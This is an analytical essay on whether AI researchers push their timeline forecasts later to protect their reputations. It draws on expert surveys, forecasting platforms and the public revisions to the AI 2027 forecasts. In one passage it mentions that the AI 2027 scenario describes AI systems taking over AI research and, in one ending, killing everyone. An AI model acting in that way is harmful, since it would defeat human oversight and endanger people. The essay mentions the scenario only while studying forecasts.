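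Schank comes closest of anyone in this history to the forecaster in the hypothesis, because he gave a much longer deadline after his first one had passed. But he seems to have changed his forecast because of what he had learned, not to avoid embarrassment. He had made the original promise in a conversation, and most of the audience would never have known about it if he hadn't brought it up. He also explained what had changed his mind. Admitting a mistake can win an audience's respect, so he may still have been thinking of his reputation, but if he had mainly feared looking foolish, he could have left the story out.

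Not everyone on the panel called for lower expectations. Schank complained that expectations were too low, meaning that researchers were building products and had forgotten how much science was left to do. Ron Ohlander, who represented the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, thought that the officials in charge of government AI programmes were level-headed and that funding would probably continue.

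### What researchers believed and what they feared

Most of the testimony Muehlhauser collected is about what researchers believed. Danny Hillis arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974 and found its AI laboratory growing explosively. A few years later the problems looked harder to him, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Nils Nilsson wrote that the field turned away from general problem-solving in the 1970s partly because building general intelligent systems was "very hard". Daniel Crevier's history describes older researchers gradually realising that "their schedule had been way ahead of reality". McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had turned out to be harder than he and his colleagues had thought. None of these statements mentions a fear of being wrong again. But they are mostly recollections, and people who had become cautious out of embarrassment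 might prefer to remember their caution as a result of what they had learned.

Many researchers turned to narrow expert systems, which also suggests that their private expectations had changed and that they weren't only being careful in public. A scientist who still expected human-level AI within twenty years would have had good reason to keep working on it. But researchers also had a financial reason to switch, because Congress had required DARPA to favour research with a military purpose.

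A careful observer could see the difficulties in AI before the famous deadlines passed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was cautious in the early 1960s even though he had no failed prediction of his own to regret. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer from any that existed, and that designing one could take very penetrating insights. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

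Fewer quotations bear on motive, and most of those concern money and respectability. McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", which would give researchers a reason to avoid sounding like cranks. His opening remarks in 1984 are the clearest case, since he asked for discipline to prevent a collapse in funding. Researchers had lost funding before. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a 1966 report found no prospect of useful results, and in 1973 the Lighthill report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. But these cuts don't show that funders punished anyone for predicting the wrong year. The translation projects lost their funding because they hadn't produced good translations.

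Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He now worried that another fad would end in another great disappointment. His account gives researchers a reputational motive for caution, but it also implies that they had earlier claimed more than they believed. Fear of a second failure could therefore have led them to forecast later dates that were closer to what they actually believed.

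The fears of the early 1980s were also mostly about what expert systems could do for business and the military. Nobody quoted here admits to giving a later date for HLMI than they believed. At least for dates, the evidence that researchers learned from past mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they feared repeating them. Fear for the field's standing and funding probably did make some researchers more careful about what they promised.

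### Always about twenty years away

If failure had made AI forecasters steadily more cautious, their timelines should have grown longer. Suppose forecasters in every decade honestly expected a wait of twenty years, but added five more for each decade of disappointment, to be safe. A forecaster in 1960 would have said twenty years, and one in 2010 would have said forty-five.

Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the year the forecaster had named or the middle of a range. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Horizons don't noticeably lengthen over time in the data, and a horizon that stays near twenty years is evidence against growing caution. It isn't conclusive, because real progress could have brought the dates forecasters believed closer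 while caution pushed the dates they published back by the same amount.

Some people explain the habit of predicting AI in about twenty years by reputation, since a forecaster's career will often end before anyone can check such a date, as Bostrom noted. Armstrong and Sotala report this explanation, but their data give a reason to doubt it. Among the 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts, 13 fell in the same range, a slightly higher share than among the experts, and most of those non-experts had no career in AI to protect. The motive would also apply just as much to someone's first prediction as to one made after a failure.

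AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* examined an edited version of the same data. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon was only 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 had very similar horizons. But most of the predictions were recent, so the correlation is weak evidence about the long run. The six predictions from before 1980 all had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of that would have been less than 2% if they had come from the same distribution as the rest. So horizons may have lengthened once, after the early failures, and then stayed about the same. Either learning or caution could have caused that shift.

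Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole set of predictions with the 15 that had already failed. The horizons looked so similar that they thought recent predictions might well have the same biases as the old ones. AI Impacts objects that short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people said ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, half of the failed predictions would be ten-year ones, although only a third of all the predictions were. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons on average than the full set. If they don't, later forecasters must have given fewer long horizons than earlier ones, which is the opposite of growing caution. The comparison is weak evidence either way because it includes only 15 failures.

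Muehlhauser has a more basic objection, which is that the collection represents very few kinds of people. In the edited version, which has 65 individual forecasts, about 70% come from just three groups:

- the earliest AI scientists, with 5 forecasts
- a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, with 18
- people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, with 23

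Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the original data. One of the institute's founders belonged to the futurists' circle, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Muehlhauser suggests that people with other connections might have found a quite different set of forecasts, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the patterns in this one.

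His objection is especially serious for the reputational hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that researchers who lived through the disappointments of the 1970s would become cautious, but they hardly appear in the collection after 1970. Most of the later forecasts come from people who had made no failed prediction in the 1960s. Even if earlier and later forecasters expected AI to take about the same number of years, that can't show how the original forecasters reacted to being wrong.

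The idea that experts tend to place advanced AI 15 to 25 years away still influences how people interpret new forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mainly by language models under human direction, call this a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias". That is a strong description, since only a third of the expert predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data fell in that range. The review applies it to a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047. Because that was 24 years away, Sarma and colleagues leave open whether progress in AI has broken the old pattern or only shifted it. But they also report that the median was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 2022 respondents had therefore put HLMI about 38 years away, well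 outside the 15-to-25-year range.

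## What repeated surveys and forecasting platforms show about AI dates

Collections of published predictions include only the views of people who chose to publish them. Surveys also reach researchers who would otherwise have said nothing, and they can be repeated with the same question a few years later. Repeated surveys are therefore better for checking whether the predicted wait for AI kept growing after the field's early failures.

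### The gap after 1972

In the first known survey, 67 computer scientists estimated in 1972 how long machines would take to reach human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% said twenty years or less, 32% said between twenty and fifty, and 42% said more than fifty (the total is 101% because of rounding). The median estimate was therefore between 1992 and 2022, or about 2014 if the answers in that range were evenly spread.

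No comparable survey seems to have followed until 2005. This 33-year gap gives little further evidence that experts had become afraid to name a date, because they choose whether to publish predictions but not whether someone surveys them. Refusals to answer would have been evidence of fear, but apparently no one surveyed experts during those years.

The gap also covers the years that matter most for the reputational hypothesis. A second survey of the same 67 people in about 1980 could have shown whether the optimists were pushing their dates back faster than the sceptics, but by 2005 the respondents were a new generation.

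*Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and her colleagues, lists 19 such surveys by 2022. Most of the aggregate forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those from 2016 on fell between 2040 and 2070. The later dates could reflect growing caution, but the surveys also questioned different people. Several of the earlier polls took place at small conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants had more reason than most to expect it. The 2016 survey contacted researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences.

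The forecast date for AI slipped 47 years in 44 years, from 2014 in the 1972 survey to 2061 in the 2016 survey. Under a constant hazard, it would have slipped 44 years, and under an unknown hazard with a = 1, it would have slipped 88. The close match to the constant hazard is partly luck, because the 2014 figure is an estimate and the surveys asked different questions. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that experts added a growing safety margin.

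### Five surveys since 2016

The main series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran them with various colleagues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The 2023 questions were nearly identical to those in the two earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Zhang's team ran a related survey in 2019.

AI Impacts' respondents estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They consider only whether this is feasible, not whether anyone will do it, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points and average the curves. The group's forecast date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

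| When asked | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2019 | 289 | 2060 (easier definition) | 41 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 (1,714 on HLMI) | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

The 2016 and 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and the journal version, by Grace and colleagues, gives the size of the 2022 sample. AI Impacts did not publish the results of the last survey until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the survey went to 19,874 email addresses and drew 2,052 replies. The researchers dropped replies from people they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. Portfolio gives the 2022 date as 2059, the figure AI Impacts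 first published, but Grace and colleagues got 2060 after cleaning the data again.

If experts push their dates back to be safe, these surveys should show it, but the dates moved earlier. With a constant hazard, the passage of time alone would have moved the date from 2061 to about 2070 over the eight and a half years between the first and last surveys. The last survey's date was more than 27 years earlier than that. The 2022 date was only one year earlier than the 2016 one, but under the same assumption, six years without HLMI should have moved it to 2067, so even that result reflects some good news about progress.

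Changes in the sample probably don't explain the shift. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinions. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, but if their share of the sample had grown by 20 percentage points, the average would have moved by only about two years. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts samples. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, including too few of them makes the survey's dates too late.

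The dates in the three most recent surveys moved by 13 years and then by five. The surveys published group results, and different people answered each time, so the shifts don't show how any one person revised a forecast. If one named forecaster had made both shifts, they could look like the reluctance to revise that economists describe, in which someone changes their mind once but publishes the change in stages. New evidence arriving in two stages would produce the same pattern.

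Early and middle dates can also move in opposite directions. On a related question about automating every occupation, the 10% date was later in 2023 than in 2016, while the 50% date was earlier. A later 10% date does not necessarily mean that researchers have lost confidence, because when the hazard is rising, years without the event delay the earliest dates most. For the forecaster with a bell-shaped belief and a 25-year median, ten such years delay the 10% date by about three years and the 50% date by less than one. Good news about the longer run can then make the 50% date earlier than before while the 10% date remains later.

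These surveys are evidence against experts generally becoming more cautious, but they provide little evidence about people whose own predictions have failed. Every aggregate forecast in the series is for a date still in the future, and most respondents had probably never published a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### What a change of wording does

AI Impacts randomly splits the respondents to each of its surveys into two halves and asks both about the same event. One half receives three probabilities and names a year for each, while the other receives three years and gives a probability for each. In 2023, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

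The two ways of asking give dates that differ by more than the 13 years the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023. That difference doesn't explain the movement, because the surveys combined the two versions in the same way each time. Even the 34-year horizon of the more pessimistic half was shorter than the combined 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for 2022. In the 2019 survey, asking people to name years for fixed probabilities shortened horizons by about 43%. Zhang and colleagues write 57%, but their figure is a coefficient of −0.57 on the logarithm of the horizon, not a percentage change.

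Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even greater effect. AI Impacts asks some people when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when they will be able to do so for every occupation. In 2023 the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In December 2024 they were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. People asked about occupations first consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may make them notice more obstacles. Some may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or answer when machines will take over jobs instead of when they could.

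Differences this large make it hard to tell what anyone's honest forecast is. Someone whose answer depends so much on the question may not have had a definite date in mind before hearing it.

A more recent poll used an easier definition of AGI and got earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October 2026, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, which puts the median between about 2029 and 2031. The sample is small, and the gap between this median and 2042 mostly reflects the difference in definitions.

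### The same researchers three years later

Repeated surveys of different people can't show whether individuals change their minds. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and matched 49 usable forecasts to the same person's earlier answer. To their knowledge, nobody had recontacted respondents to an AI forecasting survey before.

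These 49 people answered in the same format both times, with the same definition of HLMI. In 2016 their combined 50% date was 2062, and in 2019 it was 2076. The surveys were about 3.35 years apart, so the date moved later by roughly four years for every year that passed. Unlike the AI Impacts series, these forecasts moved in the direction the reputational hypothesis predicts.

The change was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance among 49 varied forecasts. But this doesn't show that the forecasters' views stayed the same. If the data fit both no change and a shift of 14 years, they also fit the smaller shifts in between that honest forecasters would make just because time had passed. The expected slippage is 3.4 years with a constant known hazard. With an unknown hazard, it is 6.7 years if a = 1 and 13.4 years if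 a = 0.5, which is nearly all of the observed change.

An honest forecaster who learned only that HLMI had not arrived could have moved her forecast this far, but only if she had held an extreme belief in 2016. With a = 0.5 and a median wait of 46 years, she would have given HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within about three and a half years and would not have reached 90% until after the year 3500. With a constant hazard and the same median, she would have reached those probabilities at about 7 and 153 years.

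The survey answers from later years look more like the constant hazard. In 2023 the group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, four and twenty-four years away. A constant hazard with that median puts the 10% point 3.6 years ahead, while a = 0.5 puts it less than two years ahead. This check is rough because it uses a different sample, and an average over people who disagree may not resemble what any one of them believes. Still, it suggests that expected slippage for the 49 was probably closer to three years than to thirteen.

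That would leave about ten years to explain. Chance is the simplest explanation, given the size of the sample. The respondents may also have learned between 2016 and 2019 that HLMI was harder than they had thought. But the wider survey shows little sign of general pessimism. Researchers in the new 2019 sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 narrower milestones. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 sample had said 2059. These dates did not correlate significantly with people's dates for HLMI, so a researcher could be impressed by progress on individual tasks and still think human-level AI was far away.

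Fear of repeating an error is a poor explanation for the remaining years. The group's first forecast for HLMI was 2062, so most respondents had not seen their predicted date pass without it. A respondent who moved from 2062 to 2076 also had no reason to expect public criticism for either year, because the survey's organizers could link each person's two answers but published only group results.

These 49 people moved their date by 14 years, while the date for the field moved by only two. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 date by the method they used in 2019 and got 2058, against 2060 for the new sample. The difference could mean that having an earlier forecast makes people more cautious, but it could also come from the wording of the question. The new sample answered an easier question, about machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid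 to do them. Had they received the 2016 definition, they might also have given a later date.

Selective participation could affect the panel too, since it includes only 49 of the original 352 people, about one in seven. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, but because each person is compared with themselves, this mainly affects how early or late the dates are, not how much they changed between surveys. Selection would matter more if researchers who had become pessimistic about AI were more willing to fill in the form again, which demographic data can't detect.

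In 2016, respondents gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* by about the middle of 2020. In 2019, with that date approaching and the milestone still unmet, a new sample put the even chance at late 2022. The date slipped by 2.2 years in the 3.35 years between surveys, less than a constant hazard predicts, even though the later question was stricter. It required a public demonstration, not just that a well-funded laboratory could manage the feat. Researchers seem to have added no extra margin as the old deadline approached.

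### When the error is pessimism

By 2022, respondents to the 2016 survey had been wrong in both directions. They had expected AI to win at a set of Atari games by late 2033 and at poker by mid-2021, but it won at Atari in 2020 and at poker in 2019. But their forecasts also implied that AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, and it reached only two. With so few milestones, that shortfall could easily be due to chance.

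*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts, alongside the general public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a round from April and May 2026 in which panellists were asked about a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

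The experts' answer of 2050 is earlier than it would otherwise be because it assumes the event happens by 2100. With a constant hazard that gives an 80% chance by 2100, the median date is 2050 if we count only the cases where the event happens by then, but about 2058 if we count all cases. Someone who reported 2050 one year and 2058 the next might therefore have only dropped the assumption, not changed their forecast.

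Panellists were also predicting what the panel would say, which isn't quite the same as predicting the event. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it, should answer 2045. The institute clarified an earlier result for a related reason. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, the original report gave 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. After criticism, the institute restored the question's original wording, which made clear that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that this scenario was the closest match.

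*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An expert who wanted to avoid repeating that error would now name an earlier date, and so would one who had learned from it. A move to earlier dates therefore wouldn't show which of the two had happened, but it would count against the claim that experts always move to later dates.

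The median also hides large differences between panellists. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter only 30%, that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Even when the median expert is too pessimistic, some panellists have been too optimistic, so panellists have different mistakes to avoid.

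Recent forecasting errors have also not all been in the same direction. In the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results gave forecasters no clear reason to favour either view.

Late forecasts are also common among people with no professional reputation to protect. According to Portfolio, members of the public expected less progress than the institute's experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. If the public expects slower progress than experts do, an expert's late date doesn't need to be explained by concern for professional reputation.

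### Sixteen months later on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast public questions and revise their forecasts as often as they like. One question asks when "weakly general AI" will arrive, which Metaculus defines as a single AI system that passes a fixed list of tests. In August 2025 the community's forecast was April 2027. By 26 July 2026, when about 1,800 people had forecast on the question, the date had moved to August 2028. Another question, about the "first general AI system", sets harder tests, including physical tasks for a robot. Its date moved only from July to October 2032 over the same period.

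In about eleven months, the first date slipped by sixteen months and the second by three. Under a constant hazard, the expected slippage is eleven months, and under an unknown hazard with a = 1, it is twenty-two. The first date's slippage lies between these, so an honest forecaster's date could have moved that much without any bad news. The second date slipped by less than the time that had passed, as it would if forecasters had a bell-shaped belief or had seen some encouraging progress.

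The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 63 months to 50. If forecasters had become more cautious in general, both dates would probably have moved later, and it is hard to see why the nearer one would have moved so much more. One possible explanation is that the nearer date depends on the details of its tests. An AI company that could pass all of them may have no reason to run them, and forecasters have to allow for that delay as a deadline approaches. The group's date can also move when new people join or those with early dates stop updating.

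These dates may already be outdated. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher earlier, to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Forecasts without an audience

Surveys and platforms are weak places to look for reputational motives. Researchers who answer a survey know that readers will see only the group result or unnamed answers. If one of the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI in 2023 had added twenty years to their date for safety, the average would have moved by about four days. That would not have improved the person's public standing, and it would have done almost nothing to protect the field's reputation.

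Respondents also seem willing to see their own views as unusual. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. These people had just given a date they believed to be unusual. Economic models of reputation predict that forecasters do this less when an audience can connect a forecast with a name.

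Some concern for reputation may remain. A researcher who has already given a date in public may repeat it in a survey, as economists apparently do with their published forecasts. Most Metaculus users go by pseudonyms, but a pseudonym can have a score and a following on the site. Still, they can abandon their accounts after an embarrassing forecast, which Ana can't do with her own name.

These forecasts are a useful baseline because the forecasters lack an audience. Suppose that in August 2025 a well-known researcher publicly predicted that Metaculus's "weakly general AI" would arrive in April 2027, and that in July 2026 she changed this to November 2029. Her date would have slipped by 31 months. The Metaculus date also started at April 2027 and slipped by 16 months over the same period, although most of its forecasters had no public name to protect. The passage of time and the news that everyone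 saw can plausibly account for about 16 months of her change. The other 15 months might reflect a reputational motive, or something she knew that the others didn't.

The baseline has to match the named forecast closely. If Ana's critics had instead used the question about the "first general AI system", whose date slipped by only three months, they would have treated 28 months as suspicious. A comparison with the AI Impacts surveys could mislead them even more. Between 2016 and 2024 the survey date moved 19 years earlier, while Ana's moved from 2025 to 2036. Her first date was 36 years earlier than the 2016 survey's, and her current one is six years earlier than the latest survey's. Given that starting gap, the same years of evidence could honestly have moved her date later and everyone else's earlier, though her critics might say that she lost her nerve as the rest of the field gained confidence.

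## AI forecasters who changed their dates in public

Survey respondents can change their dates without anybody noticing, but a few AI forecasters are publicly associated with a particular year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI systems might take over programming and AI research in 2027 and then design increasingly capable successors. The scenario has two endings, including one in which the AI systems kill everyone.

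AI 2027 is a scenario whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-author Eli Lifland make forecasts at the AI Futures Project, a research group. Both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. None of their 50% dates passed in those two years, so neither was reacting to a deadline he had missed. But 2027 was getting close, and critics took the later dates as proof that the scenario had been wrong.

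### From 2027 to 2030 and back

In early 2026, Lifland used the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to list all the medians that he and Kokotajlo could document.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's 50% date for AGI | Lifland's 50% date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (Kokotajlo), 2021 (Lifland) | 2050, then 2030 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
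| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo now use "AGI" for an AI that matches or beats the best human experts at almost any intellectual task. Some of the older figures are for related events rather than AGI in this sense. Lifland's 2060 was for "transformative AI", and Kokotajlo's 2050 is a rough conversion of the 40% chance he gave to high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

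When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were both already later than 2027. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in January 2024. They call 2027 their modal year, the single most likely one. The median falls later than the mode when a forecaster allows for long delays.

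They added a note about this to the scenario's website in November 2025. Kokotajlo had publicly given 2028 as his median in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, which suggests the note was not an excuse invented once the date looked unlikely.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. If the forecast event had a known, constant chance of happening each month, nine months without it would move the median nine months later. The expected shift for Kokotajlo was probably smaller, because someone whose most likely year is 2027 doesn't give much probability to 2025. At least a year and a half of his shift therefore needs another explanation.

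### The reasons they gave

Kokotajlo said in February 2025 that he moved his date to 2028 mainly because of an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about what AI systems would still lack after mastering the benchmarks. In August he cited a conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt. In November he said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland attributed his July move to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to "downlift", evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. His November move followed early results from a new model.

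Both men then reversed direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier.

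Most of the reasons concerned data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the programming tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated that this length doubled every five and a half months. After METR revised its method and the two forecasters added results for newer systems, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to four months and Lifland lowered his to four and a half.

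Kokotajlo also reduced what he thought an automated coder would need to do. He had expected it to need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would reach a target one third as long about six months sooner. This judgement could account for more than a third of the shift in his forecast.

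In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had again moved slightly earlier. The larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

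### What fear and pride would predict

A forecaster whose main fear was predicting too early again would move dates later when progress was slow and hardly move them earlier when it was fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later in 2025, when they thought progress was disappointing. In April 2026, three months after newspapers mocked that delay, they moved them earlier again, toward the dates that had embarrassed them. Fear of another miss can't explain that change, and it is especially hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's decision to lower his three-year threshold for an automated coder. No measurement required the change, so a nervous forecaster could have kept the old figure.

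Attachment to the old forecast better fits the forecasters' revisions in 2026. Each revision that year moved their dates closer to the scenario that made them famous, and the title of their November update says the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". But the same attachment should have kept their dates close to 2027 during 2025, when they moved them away from it.

The changes in both years are consistent with learning from evidence, but they don't prove that the forecasters reported exactly what they believed. The April update is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", so its authors knew that readers would take moves in both directions as a sign of honesty. Someone who added a fixed safety margin to every date would also have moved later and then earlier, because the evidence changed direction.

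Kokotajlo moved his date later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. This is not very surprising, because an honest forecaster's date drifts later while nothing happens. His three moves in a row to earlier dates, in April, August and November 2026, are harder to explain. Either he repeatedly got news that pointed to an earlier date, or he was slow to take in the news he already had.

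Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the November changes, by the AI Futures Project and others, "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". He thinks the AI companies' own statements should have moved forecasters months before METR's report did. If he is right, then for most of 2026 Kokotajlo's published dates were later than the evidence justified. Kokotajlo may have been cautious after 2025, or he may have reasonably doubted what the companies say about themselves.

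Naam makes nearly the opposite criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. He also argues that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He thinks the forecasters are honest but relied on tests that are too tidy. If he is right, the November dates are too early because the forecasters had poor data, not because they wanted attention.

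### How the press reported the delay

Newspapers treated the later dates that forecasters gave in 2025 as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on the *Guardian*'s coverage, contrasted the scenario's date of 2027 for fully autonomous programming with a new estimate of the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence.

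The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared an old mode with a new figure that was closer to a median, which exaggerated the slippage. Several newspapers had also mistaken the default numbers on the group's website, which were based on Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. One of the authors says in a reply under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they wrote to each publication. Only one answered, and it denied making a mistake.

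Critics were harsher. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus again called the scenario "a work of fiction" and said stories like it were practically marketing for companies that raise money by promising AGI soon. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been misled.

All this happened before 2027 had begun, so changing a date can damage a forecaster's reputation before the original forecast is proved wrong. A forecaster who foresaw such a reaction would have a reason to keep quiet about small changes and stand by the original year. Kokotajlo and Lifland cared how readers judged them, since they wrote to newspapers, added a note to the scenario and changed the website's default display. They defended their record by explaining their earlier forecasts and did not alter later ones to protect it.

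Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said in coverage relayed by Antena 3 that many people had pushed their dates back over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities are. If people with no connection to *AI 2027* also pushed their dates back then, news they had all seen is a likelier cause than one group's embarrassment.

### Moving milestones

The AI Futures Project also changed the event it was forecasting, so the headline years in its updates are not directly comparable. In April 2025 it gave dates for a "superhuman coder". In its next model, it forecast the automated coder instead, which it describes as a somewhat weaker milestone that should therefore arrive earlier. The November 2026 update is mainly about a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the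 world's best human researchers.

The authors also changed their assumptions. Until August 2026 they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some had assumed that nobody would. Since then, all their forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate and puts her median for AGI two years away if nobody interferes, but gives a 20% chance that governments hold it back for decades. Her overall median is then about two years and ten months away. If she stops counting the slowdown, her published date moves ten months earlier even though her beliefs haven't changed.

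### Cotra, Kurzweil and Musk

Ajeya Cotra's best-known error was in the other direction. In 2020 her median for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she was by then picturing a less demanding milestone. Progress had also been faster than most people expected. In 2023 she described on Planned Obsolescence a contest in which superforecasters predicted that the best AI system would score about 13% on a competition mathematics test by June 2022. The best system scored 50%. Lifland says the same surprise led him to move his date from 2060 to 2050, and that he had "badly underestimated" progress.

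Embarrassment about having underestimated AI progress could make a forecaster overcorrect and publish dates that are too early. Cotra's article includes a small check on this, the forecasts of Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest. He had been even more pessimistic than the superforecasters in 2021, and in 2022 he made new predictions for the following July. The result for mathematics was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the result for a broad exam in many subjects was at the 66th, slightly above. If he had exaggerated to avoid a second underestimate, both results would probably have fallen well below his median. Two results are limited evidence, but they suggest that he learned from his mistake without overcorrecting.

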